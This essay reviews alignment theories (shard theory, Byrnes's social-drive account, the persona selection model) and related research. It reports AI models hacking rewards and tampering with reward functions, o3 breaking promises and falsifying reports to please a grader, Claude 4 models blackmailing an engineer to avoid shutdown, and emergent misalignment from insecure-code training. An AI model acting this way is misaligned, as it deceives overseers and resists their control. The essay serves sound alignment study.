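Certain learning algorithms provably end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume, roughly, that the learner tries everything. If a drug on the other side of the world had a high value, that value would spread back through each step leading to the drug until such a learner set out to fetch it. Real systems don't explore like this, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself. In a comment on LawrenceC's summary, Turner imagined a StarCraft program that could earn a million points through a glitch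 requiring 300 exact moves in a row. Training updates the program only on what it does, so it would almost certainly never learn the trick.

Turner also argues that selection for reward need not produce agents that want reward, just as evolution selected for spreading genes without producing creatures that want to spread them.

If Turner is right, one much-discussed disaster scenario is less likely, in which an AI wants a high reward signal for its own sake and so takes control of the reward button and stops anyone who might take it back. An AI that wants clean floors has no such motive, but it may have learned to value the wrong thing about clean floors and throw away objects that people still need. Turner accepts that a superintelligence would be deadly if it mainly valued something irrelevant, such as paperclips, and did not care about people. But he thinks developers should stop looking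 for a reward formula that would be safe for an AI to maximise, and instead ask which thoughts each reward will strengthen.

### What genes can and cannot reach

Turner's argument about genes starts with a problem for developers who want an AI to value trees. The AI will learn a concept of a tree, but nobody knows in advance where or how the network will encode it, so developers cannot write a program beforehand that checks whether the AI is thinking about trees. Genes are limited in the same way with a brain that hasn't yet learned anything. They can build a circuit that detects something like a cute face, because the nerve cells carrying signals from the eye are in a predictable place. Turner infers that they cannot build one that detects the thought of a friend, of death or of cheating on a partner, because each person has to learn these concepts.

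An inborn circuit could detect thoughts about other people if everyone's concept of a person formed in much the same part of the brain. But Turner points out that the brains of people blind from birth organise themselves very differently. A circuit tied to the usual location would miss their thoughts about other people, so if concern for others depended on that circuit, they should lack that concern.

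Pope and Turner find this hopeful because most people care about others. If genes cannot build that concern directly into the brain, it must come from a simpler combination of crude rewards, learning, and ordinary life among other people. Developers cannot locate an AI's concept of kindness either, but they can choose its rewards and experiences.

The step from people to AI systems is weaker. At most, the argument shows that some simple set of rewards leads a human brain to care about others when it develops among humans. It doesn't identify those rewards, and evolution had a vast number of attempts at finding them. Steven Byrnes agrees that genes mostly supply rewards, learning rules and a few fixed reactions, but he thinks inborn social drives play a larger part in making people kind. Critics also cite twin studies suggesting that many values are partly heritable, though genes could affect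 a value without specifying a circuit for it.

Turner has become less sure of the premise too. In 2022 he thought there was less than a 4% chance that genes could detect several such thoughts directly. He changed his estimate to 8% and then to 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a training method that steers what a network learns about a chosen subject into a chosen part of the network. If developers can do that, genes might do something similar in a brain, although Turner doesn't know whether they do.

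### Drugs and deliberation

Some people do organise their lives around a reward, such as an addictive drug. Shard theory can account for addiction, since a drug strengthens whatever thoughts led to taking it. If people simply wanted reward, it would be harder to explain why so few of those who know what heroin does seek it out. Udell argues that their current values keep them away, because they foresee heroin strengthening one desire until it crowds out everything else they care about. A commenter on LawrenceC's summary suggested keeping a young AI from reaching its own reward until it understands enough to avoid the temptation by itself.

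Turner concedes that ordinary people want reward to some extent. He thinks most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. In the comments on LawrenceC's summary, he estimated about a 60% chance that trained agents will care about reward at least somewhat for its own sake, and roughly a 2–5% chance that it will be their main motive.

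LawrenceC thinks the danger is greater than that. If a robot only ever bins rubbish, a wish for clean floors explains its rewards as well as a wish for reward does. If developers also train it to write sonnets and solve mazes, a wish for clean floors no longer explains its success, but a wish for reward still does. More varied training leaves fewer other goals that always coincide with reward, so it should favour an agent that pursues reward itself. Turner had mentioned this possibility in 2022. The objection is serious because developers now train language models on a very wide range of tasks.

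*Shard Theory - is it true for humans?* (ErisApprentice, 2024) compares shard theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits what is known about conditioning, but objects that the theory does not address top-down influences such as deliberate thought, which may make the learning of values less tied to particular situations. For example, someone might read an argument about factory farming and stop eating meat without any obvious reward for doing so.

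Udell explains moral reflection as a kind of bargaining, in which shards look for one rule that gives each of them what it wants in the situations the rule covers. This resembles how philosophers test a moral theory against their intuitions about cases. It might also explain why someone would turn down the best-paid legal career because they fear it would make them more selfish. But Udell admits the theory does not explain well how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes long after the event and without any new reward or punishment. The old reward circuits should have no access to this better understanding. Udell thinks unexplained cases like this might well falsify the theory.

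If reflection can remake people's values, an AI's values might also change after training. This is one of the late complications Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

### A test on a maze-solving agent

LawrenceC also complains that nobody has given a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network. If every learned influence on behaviour counts as a shard, the theory may be able to explain any behaviour after the fact. Turner himself has said that calling it a theory may have been a mistake. But shard theory does rule some things out, since it requires every learned value to have a history of reward behind it. It also implies that a trained agent will often have several goals that depend on the situation, which researchers can look for.

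In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) studied a network of 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the empty corner.

The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose at some point between the cheese and the corner. Always guessing that it would go to the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese affected the network's choice even when the number of steps was the same, which suggests that seeing cheese nearby led the network to pursue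 it.

The researchers found eleven channels in the network (grids of activity that each cover the whole maze) that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese in the other maze was in the same place. Raising one of 32,768 activity values often sent the network to a place the researchers had picked, though they could not send it everywhere.

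This is good evidence that reward can produce an agent with more than one goal, where the situation determines which one it pursues, but it is weak evidence for the hopeful part of shard theory. The network is tiny, it cannot reflect on what it does, and one of the goals it learned was to go to a corner, which nobody wanted it to value.

### Models that already know about reward

Turner's 2022 case relied partly on timing. Children value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system, and he expected an AI to form its main values before it had any thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner (2025), in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, withdraws this argument as it applies to language models. They are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that crave it, before reinforcement learning begins,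 so rewards can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now thinks direct reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because a model trained on text that describes clever AIs as chasing reward may act accordingly.

Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system whose main aim is reward. A model that writes the expected answers into its code to pass a test has found an unintended way to appear to do the task, and it need not be pursuing a high score. Turner cites an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that gradually led a model toward tampering with its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. A reader replied that newer models such as OpenAI's o3 seem to aim to "solve the task", sometimes by interfering with the code that checks their work, and that this is closer to pursuing reward than to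 pursuing what people intended.

Turner also described a result that would prove him wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have to produce a system that, in varied situations, chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a model's motives than earlier work had. They studied versions of o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Loyalty to the developers and a wish to please the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, look the same until they conflict, as care and flattery do. The researchers created a conflict by changing what the model believed. They trained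 one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. If they had stated the preferences in a prompt, the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish a coding task. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version of the model, the figures were 40% and 24%. A model loyal to its developers would have done the opposite, because the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing had also learned that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking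 by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study, report the same pattern in a test where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

The late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the biggest change was that it became more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. The effect also appeared in harmless choices of coding style, where the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers during training. Its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

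These results do not meet Turner's criterion. The model finished its task and made no attempt to change its reward, and Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But the results make the 2022 claim much less reassuring, because a model can be dishonest to please a grader without trying to seize the reward button. Shard theory itself gives a reason to expect this. If thinking about what the grader wants helps a model succeed at many different tasks, reward will strengthen that way of thinking in all of them.

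Højmark and colleagues doubt that more varied training examples would solve the problem, because a reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader wants would score well on those too.

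## The argument that human kindness depends on inborn drives that AI systems lack

Pope and Turner find it encouraging that ordinary life and a few crude rewards lead most children to care about other people. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who has worked on AI safety since 2021, accepts much of this picture but thinks that kindness depends on some peculiar rewards that evolution built for social life. He thinks an AI system that lacked them could learn a great deal about kindness without caring about it.

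Byrnes mainly considers a hypothetical kind of AI that he calls brain-like, which would learn roughly as a brain does but with a reward that programmers wrote.

### A part that learns and a part that steers

In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), a chapter of his online series on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into regions that learn from scratch and regions that don't. The first group makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The second, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely specified by the genes. It raises goosebumps in the cold, and it makes mice flee when a dark shape expands overhead, since the shape is often a descending bird. Byrnes calls this group the Steering Subsystem because it sends the reward signals that train the learning regions.

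He thinks the squirrel cortex and the human cortex are roughly similar learning systems, and that squirrels and humans end up wanting different things mostly because their rewards differ. In a deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel brainstem rewards burying nuts. Similarly, one learning program can become good at chess or at Go, depending on its data and reward.

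Concepts such as debt, popularity and soy sauce are not in the steering part of the brain. They form in the cortex, in places that cannot be predicted from the genes, so Turner doubted that any inborn circuit could react to the thought of a friend. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a way around the problem.

Fear of spiders is his simpler case. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to a skittering shape, sets off alarm and pulls the person's attention to the spider. A learning circuit then associates the alarm with whatever the person is thinking about at that moment. Before long, hearing that there is a spider behind the sofa sets off the alarm. The inborn reaction has become attached to a learned concept, although the genes did not specify where in the brain that concept would be stored.

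Responding to other people's feelings requires an extra step. Suppose Ana sees her friend Ben. Detectors for faces, voices and eye contact respond, and Byrnes suggests that for a fraction of a second Ana's brain stops attending to her own bodily sensations. Any feeling represented in her cortex at that moment therefore comes from her idea of Ben. Another circuit has learned from Ana's own pleasures and pains which patterns in the cortex go with feeling good or bad, and it now responds to the feelings she imagines Ben having. If she regards Ben as a friend, his pleasure produces reward and his distress a penalty. If she regards him as an enemy, the reverse happens. The rewards and penalties are stronger when the encounter feels important to her.

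This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's conjecture that primates used their own brains as models of their neighbours' brains. They took it as a reason to expect no such kindness from AI, but Byrnes hopes engineers could copy the mechanism or something like it.

### Sympathy and approval

Byrnes uses "Sympathy Reward" to mean the pleasure of thinking that a friend feels good and the displeasure of thinking that a friend feels bad. Someone who hears that a distant friend is miserable feels worse, and feels relief once the friend has cheered up. This reward can lead people to help, but Byrnes notes in *Social drives 1* (2025) that people can also get relief by not thinking about the friend, or by persuading themselves that the friend is fine, unimportant or an enemy.

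The same circuit produces Approval Reward when a person interacts with or imagines someone who is thinking about them. This happens often, because people who make eye contact or say hello are usually paying attention to the person they are greeting. In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes describes someone who wears baggy jeans that their friends like and feels a little pride even when alone, from faintly imagining how the friends would react. Byrnes suspects that a typical person does something like this thousands of times a day, mostly without noticing. Approval Reward produces flattery, sugar-coating and status games, but it also makes people want to help others and to be someone their friends would admire.

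*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) considers what would happen if a very powerful AI had sympathy alone. Sympathy creates a desire for people to feel more pleasure and less displeasure. A capable system would search for the actions that best produce that outcome, and people's stated wishes would count only so far as they affected how people felt. It might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips, or replace humanity with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

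Byrnes thinks ordinary people feel a weak version of this pull. Sympathy gives them some reason to slip a magical antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but most would not do it. He attributes this restraint to Approval Reward, which makes people proud of respecting others' wishes and ashamed of violating them. People can feel pride or shame about an action itself, so these feelings can rule out a plan even when its result looks good. He expects scrupulous honesty and sincere helpfulness to come from Approval Reward too.

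An AI that wanted universal bliss and also respected social norms might still gradually shift those norms until they allowed what it wanted. Byrnes answers that an AI that cared about its own character and could plan ahead might notice this and object. He also reasons that infinitely strong sympathy would override every other motive and infinitely weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should matter without taking over. But a motive of intermediate strength can still do harm, and nobody knows what the right strength would be.

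### Why a good upbringing might not be enough

If kindness depends on rewards, raising an AI among kind people will not make it kind unless it has the right rewards. Byrnes's main human evidence is high-functioning sociopaths, two of whom he says he has known very well. They understand science and other people, carry out elaborate plans and can correctly answer questions about what is ethical, but ethics does not motivate them. He compares moral advice to telling someone that they ought to have pebbles in their ears. If the listener keeps asking why, the answers must eventually reach something the listener already cares about, and Byrnes thinks social instincts supply it.

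Sociopaths show that human-level intelligence can exist without much kindness, even in someone who grew up in a human culture, but not that social instincts are the only possible source of kindness. They may also differ from other people in more than these instincts. Byrnes himself suspects that the root cause of sociopathy is a generally low level of bodily arousal.

He expects developers to include drives that a system needs to become intelligent, such as curiosity, and drives that serve the developers' own purposes, such as a reward for increasing a bank balance. The bank-balance reward would work well until the system became clever enough to borrow money or hack the bank. Developers don't need to understand sympathy to build a capable system, and nobody currently knows how to program it.

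Shard theory describes an easier route to kindness, in which reward for a friend's smile gradually produces concern for the friend. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Byrnes lists shard theory among the explanations of human behaviour that he finds wrong, vague or unsatisfying, partly because he thinks a desire lasts only while it keeps predicting reward. If only seeing a spider were unpleasant, people would learn to feel better by closing their eyes. Similarly, if only visible smiles produced reward, the girl who keeps her classmate's secret should eventually learn that his feelings don't matter when she cannot see them. Byrnes thinks human concern survives because the reward circuit also responds to thoughts, so just believing a friend is unhappy is unpleasant.

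Most reinforcement learning in AI rewards visible behaviour and results. Byrnes imagines an owner who secretly presses a reward button when they notice a robot following the rules. He expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following the rules, which it could satisfy while breaking them in private. Turner would reply that if a robot already cared about the rules, it would avoid experiences that made it care less.

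Whether early concern would last depends partly on how long reward keeps changing the system. Developers could stop the updates while the system's motives were still good, but Byrnes sees a risk in both stopping and continuing. If the updates continue, the system may meet situations where the reward no longer matches what people intended. If they stop, the system will still learn about the world, and its old reactions may come to mean something different. He leans towards continuing but is not comfortable with either choice.

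### Today's language models

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes limits his prediction of ruthless artificial superintelligence (ASI) to systems that get their power by searching for whatever actions achieve a result, mainly agents that plan ahead and learn by reinforcement. He does not think today's language models are ruthless, since in his view they got nearly all their abilities from imitating people, who mostly are not ruthless.

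This also explains why his worry about upbringing does not apply directly to language models. A model that has learned to predict the next word can output its prediction, and so behave like the people who wrote the text. Children can't turn predictions into speech this way, because they predict the sounds a parent will make, while speaking requires commands to the muscles of the throat and mouth. Hearing kind speech therefore doesn't automatically make a child speak kindly.

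Byrnes nevertheless expects superintelligence to be ruthless unless someone finds a way to prevent it. He thinks that if language models keep relying on imitation, they will never get far beyond human knowledge, and a different kind of AI will replace them. If developers change the models to overcome this limit, he expects the change to introduce the dangerous kind of search.

Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To build up new science as humanity did, they would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that over such a long time only success in achieving goals could guide that choice, and that selecting ideas this way would gradually dilute what the models had learned from human writing.

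A commenter objected that humans built their civilisation by pursuing goals and did not all become ruthless, because they had social instincts. The commenter suggested that language models may have absorbed something like those instincts from people and could perhaps keep them as they learned. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of the models' training. Byrnes replied that models imitate what people know at a given moment much better than they imitate the way people change as they learn.

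Byrnes made this argument in February 2026, when he expected superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI. Language models have improved very quickly since then, so the case in which developers modify these models deserves more attention now. Højmark and colleagues measured growing deference to the grader in o3 during reinforcement learning, which is at least consistent with his prediction. That finding doesn't settle whether humane habits learned from text would survive much more such training, and Byrnes has said he feels unable to take a side on that question.

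### Approval when nobody could find out

When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures himself getting caught and feeling ashamed. If the desire for approval works this way, it might restrain only those who could be caught, and a superintelligence could find lies that nobody would discover. It might also brainwash people into admiring it. Byrnes says he went back and forth on this problem for a long time.

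On the hopeful side, a feeling does not vanish as soon as a belief changes. A person may still be anxious sitting on a sealed box with a spider inside, despite knowing that it cannot escape. People also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, which gives them no reason to brainwash anyone. When Byrnes examined his own honesty, he found that he dreads being caught in a lie even by people who wouldn't much mind, but is hardly bothered by annoying people with something he is sure is true. He concluded that his main motive is pride in being honest and correct.

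But he thinks such pride is robust only if it develops in the right way. A man might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine, or because he loves the taste himself and comes to admire others who share it. Byrnes distrusts the first route for an AI because dishonest actions may also please a supervisor, and seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He would rather give the AI a strong dislike of confusion and hope that this grows into pride in finding and sharing the truth. This is currently his favourite plan, although he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

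This reply relies heavily on one unusually scrupulous person's observation of himself, and he acknowledges that he may not be typical. Private pride may also need occasional contact with people who might actually object, since some people start behaving badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. Byrnes suggests that engineers could perhaps adjust whatever makes such contact necessary, but he does not know how.

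### How much the neuroscience supports

Byrnes is very confident that the brain has a learning part and a steering part, but much less confident about his proposed social circuit, which he calls speculative and oversimplified at best. He believes scientists have not yet identified the cells that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. In June 2026 he advised readers to skip *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, his earlier essay on why people like and admire one another, because so little of it still seemed right to him.

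Some evidence fits the idea that human kindness depends on inborn drives. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes cites studies of rodents in which groups of cells in the hypothalamus drive inborn social reactions. Rats will free a trapped companion, but only if they are friendly towards it. He admits that this could have a simpler explanation, such as rats finding another rat's happy squeak rewarding. For humans, the Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils shrank both when they helped someone and when they watched someone else help. This suggests that the infants found the end of another person's suffering rewarding whether or not they got credit for helping. The study doesn't show which brain circuit was responsible.

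One reader argued that Approval Reward might keep people punishing those who break norms but could not have started the practice, because people would not expect approval for punishing others until they had seen it happen. Byrnes suggested that punishment begins with ordinary conflicts, such as two sisters getting angry with each other because they want different dinners. Onlookers learn that anger reveals what a person values, and can then use anger to show their own values. The reader found this plausible.

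Another critic pointed out that people can feel real compassion for an injured enemy soldier, although the circuit should make an enemy's pain pleasant. Byrnes has suggested elsewhere that the same person can seem like a friend one moment and an enemy the next, depending on what the observer notices. That might explain the compassion, but if perceptions of friend and enemy can change so easily, the theory becomes hard to test.

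Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes research that attributes learning, obeying and enforcing norms to a dedicated set of psychological mechanisms. If that is right, Byrnes is wrong to explain norm-following as a by-product of wanting approval. His broader argument could still hold, because people would have inborn mechanisms for moral behaviour that an AI might lack. The mistake would matter much more to engineers trying to copy the mechanism, because they need to know how it works.

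### Human drives in a different kind of learner

Even a correct copy of a human drive might not have the same effects in a machine. Human instincts work in people who have human bodies, grow up in human cultures and learn at human speed, and Byrnes warns against assuming that the same drives would produce the same behaviour under other conditions. He told one commenter that he had "strong concerns" that Approval Reward would not work on such an AI, though he has no proof that it would fail.

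He thinks engineers would have some advantages over evolution. They could choose whose approval the system wants, whereas parents cannot choose whose approval their teenagers want. They could leave out spite by making the system treat everyone as a friend. They could also train detectors for human faces and speech, so that the system would feel sympathy for people but not spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears.

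Each change could cause new problems. If the system understands other people's emotions by drawing on its own, it might misread an emotion that engineers had removed. Byrnes suggests that engineers may have to keep spite, at a very low level or only during training. A system could develop sympathy by watching videos, but to learn to want approval, it would need live people to react to it. If it thought a hundred times faster than they did, it would get very few reactions relative to the amount of thinking it did.

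## The argument that language models take on human characters from text

Byrnes attributes the mildness of today's language models to their imitation of people. In *The Persona Selection Model*, three researchers at Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), develop a similar idea into a general account of AI assistants. They propose that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, post-training starts with the real and fictional people humans have written about, rather than with a blank or alien mind. They don't claim the idea as their own, since other writers had been describing language models as simulators of characters since 2022.

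### From predicting text to playing a character

A model that predicts text well has to predict people. Marks and colleagues gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a story to continue, in which Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. The model had David give her a lukewarm reference, which required keeping track of what each of them knew and wanted. Marks and colleagues call such a simulated character a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes stiffly at work and casually to friends still has one persona if their values stay the same.

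A base model can serve as a crude assistant even before post-training. Developers write a document that looks like a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant, put a new question at the end, and let the model fill in the assistant's next line. Post-training then adjusts the model so that these lines become more helpful and accurate. According to Marks and colleagues, even after this training the user is still talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and beliefs people can sensibly discuss although he never existed.

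The theory allows that post-training can teach skills that no character in the text had, such as the commands for Anthropic's software tools. It also allows that the Assistant can differ from one conversation to the next, and that the model sometimes drops the character altogether. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether understanding the Assistant would explain everything an AI system does.

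If the theory is even roughly right, it weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the easiest mechanism for training to find will be an odd proxy. For a network that can already simulate thousands of honest and helpful people, the easiest mechanism may be to simulate one of them. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution adapting one ancestral forelimb for many purposes instead of creating new limbs from scratch. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, found the general picture so reassuring that he quit his AI safety job, seeing no point in more speculative work.

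### Training examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues state their theory in terms of Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of new evidence. Pretraining gives the network a probability for each kind of character the Assistant might be. Each post-training example, which pairs an input with a response, then raises the probability of the characters who would be likely to respond that way and lowers the probability of the others.

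Suppose there are only two possibilities, a careful assistant with a probability of 99% and a malicious one with 1%. Developers train the model on an example in which a user asks for ordinary code and the Assistant writes code with a security hole. Say a careful assistant would do this 1% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time. Bayes' rule gives:

probability of "malicious" = (0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.01) = 0.008 / 0.0179 ≈ 0.45

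One example has raised the probability of "malicious" from 1% to about 45%, and a second would raise it above 98%. These numbers are invented, and a real training step usually changes the probability much less, but they illustrate how a narrow bad habit could spread. A malicious character who writes insecure code would probably also lie and sabotage, so evidence for the character is also evidence for lying and sabotage. This is how Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code then expressed wishes to harm people.

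Suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. Both characters would then write it equally often, say 90% of the time, and the probability that the character is malicious would stay at 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.891), or 1%. Researchers have found that adding such a request to the training examples prevents the broader misbehaviour. Anthropic's summary compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and a child learning to play a bully in a school play.

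This gives developers a different question to ask about each response they reward, namely what sort of person would give it. An assistant with confidential instructions could answer a user who asks about them with "I don't know" or "I can't say". Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so rewarding it might make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things.

In the forum discussion of *The persona selection model*, one reader objected that the theory could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm, so the theory's supporters could have cited that fact if the trained models had stayed harmless. A co-author replied that the training code did not look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that in about a sixth of the examples the Assistant gave everyone on the machine full access to a file without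 being asked. The co-author added that the theory predicts only more malice than before, and that broadly malicious behaviour is still quite rare in these models.

Adding a third character to the example helps to settle this. If the starting probabilities are 94% careful, 5% careless and 1% malicious, and the careless character writes insecure code half the time, then one example of insecure code raises "careless" to 59% and "malicious" to 19%. The existence of many careless programmers therefore weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it. The reader's wider complaint is still fair, because it is easier to explain known results than to predict new ones. But the reader conceded that it was harder to explain away another result, in which models trained to use archaic bird names began answering as if they lived in the 19th century.

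### Villains in the text

Human writing is full of swindlers and tyrants as well as helpers, and post-training could strengthen any of these characters by accident. AI characters are a particular problem because one of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, and the AIs in fiction include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark about not revealing its secret goal. The model continued that the goal was to make paperclips. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded wanting to make paperclips, but an AI obsessed with making them is a stock example in writing about AI risk.

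*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that if post-training builds the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, the Assistant may end up with a mix of values that nobody intended. Starting from human characters makes an AI's goals easier to recognise but does not make them good. Marks and colleagues also think that a character modelled on people might resent its developers if it believed they had mistreated it. They recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

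In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chats. In an unfamiliar situation where it could act on its own, the model seems to have read the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

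### Writing better characters

Developers can respond by writing the characters they want models to take on. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, which *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes as a document to teach the chatbot how to think. Its primary author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, told W Magazine (*Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*) that developers should at least try to teach models to be good the way they teach people. Marks and colleagues see the constitution partly as an attempt to invent a kind of character that fiction rarely supplies, for example one that is comfortable with being turned off or having no lasting memory.

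Kutasov and colleagues tested several ways of passing such a character on. The obvious method, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in situations much like the tests, lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set, in which the AI advised a user with an ethical dilemma instead of facing temptation itself, did as well as the best of these. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit the constitution. Without it, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

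They also trained models on invented documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, written in the style of pretraining text. Training on a large set of these cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many showed a character calmly handling a difficult conversation and described its inner state. This result fits the theory well, because the documents contained almost no demonstrations of what to do in the test.

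But the type of document seems to matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that documents describing how an AI should act in specific dangerous situations work much better than fiction featuring a well-behaved AI. Kutasov and colleagues also could not close a gap that remains after training, where a model may give one answer when asked what Claude thinks and another when asked what it thinks itself. Even Claude Opus 4.5 does this, so it has not fully taken on the character that its developers wrote.

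### Self-descriptions and network activity

Some of the evidence for the theory comes from assistants that talk as if they were human. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies" when asked why humans crave sugar. OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook. A Claude model that ran a vending business promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. This is fairly weak evidence, since a system that merely copied common phrases might write "our ancestors" too. Displays of emotion are slightly stronger evidence. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and played worse when it did, which developers would not reward.

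Researchers have also found patterns in the networks' internal activity that are active when a model reads about sycophantic or secretive people. When they strengthen such a pattern, the Assistant becomes sycophantic or secretive. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that patterns for character traits formed within the first 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model, and could still steer the finished assistant. According to *Whether, Not Which* (2026), a simple probe can read emotion as accurately from a base model as from its post-trained version.

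The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds that role prompts can push AI chatbots out of...* describes a study of where the Assistant sits among the other characters. Researchers had three open models play 275 roles and found one main direction along which the models' internal activity varied. Tutors and evaluators were at one end, near the Assistant, and ghosts and hermits were at the other. The models stayed near the Assistant's end when they helped with code. They drifted away in conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with AI consciousness, and sometimes began to encourage users' delusions. Limiting the drift cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists in the base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters.

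The Assistant's reuse of patterns from pretraining is the best evidence for the theory, because post-training could have built the Assistant from new patterns. However, Marks and colleagues warn that patterns from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. Studies may therefore find mostly old patterns because those are the ones their tools can detect.

### Evidence that does not fit

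Assistants also do things that no human character would. They have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 3 + 5 = 8 and then agreed with it in the next sentence. Marks and colleagues argue that the model is still portraying the Assistant in these cases, but badly, as when a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C because the author believes it. This explanation is plausible for arithmetic, but if every unhuman act can count as a bad performance of a human character, such acts can hardly ever be evidence against the theory.

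In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about human characters who give advice. In 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. After training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of its conversations with users who insulted it, and in none with users who stayed polite. In another experiment, a character's body language suggested a dislike of spreadsheets, though the character never said so and still gave good advice about them. A model trained on those stories chose a spreadsheet task over one that involved comforting someone 16% of the time, compared with 43% after training on neutral stories.

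In the Bayesian version of the theory, a story about a human adviser is not direct evidence about the Assistant, which leaves open why the Assistant would pick up the adviser's habits. Many of the habits it picked up were also arbitrary, such as talking about bees when told not to do something, and belong to no recognisable type of person. *Story Imprinting* suggests that the network instead carries a habit over from one situation to others that it represents in a similar way. The Assistant picked up habits about 50% of the time from helpful characters and 10% from dismissive ones. It also copied characters with mugs and sweatshirts from elite universities more often than otherwise identical characters with merchandise from less prestigious ones.

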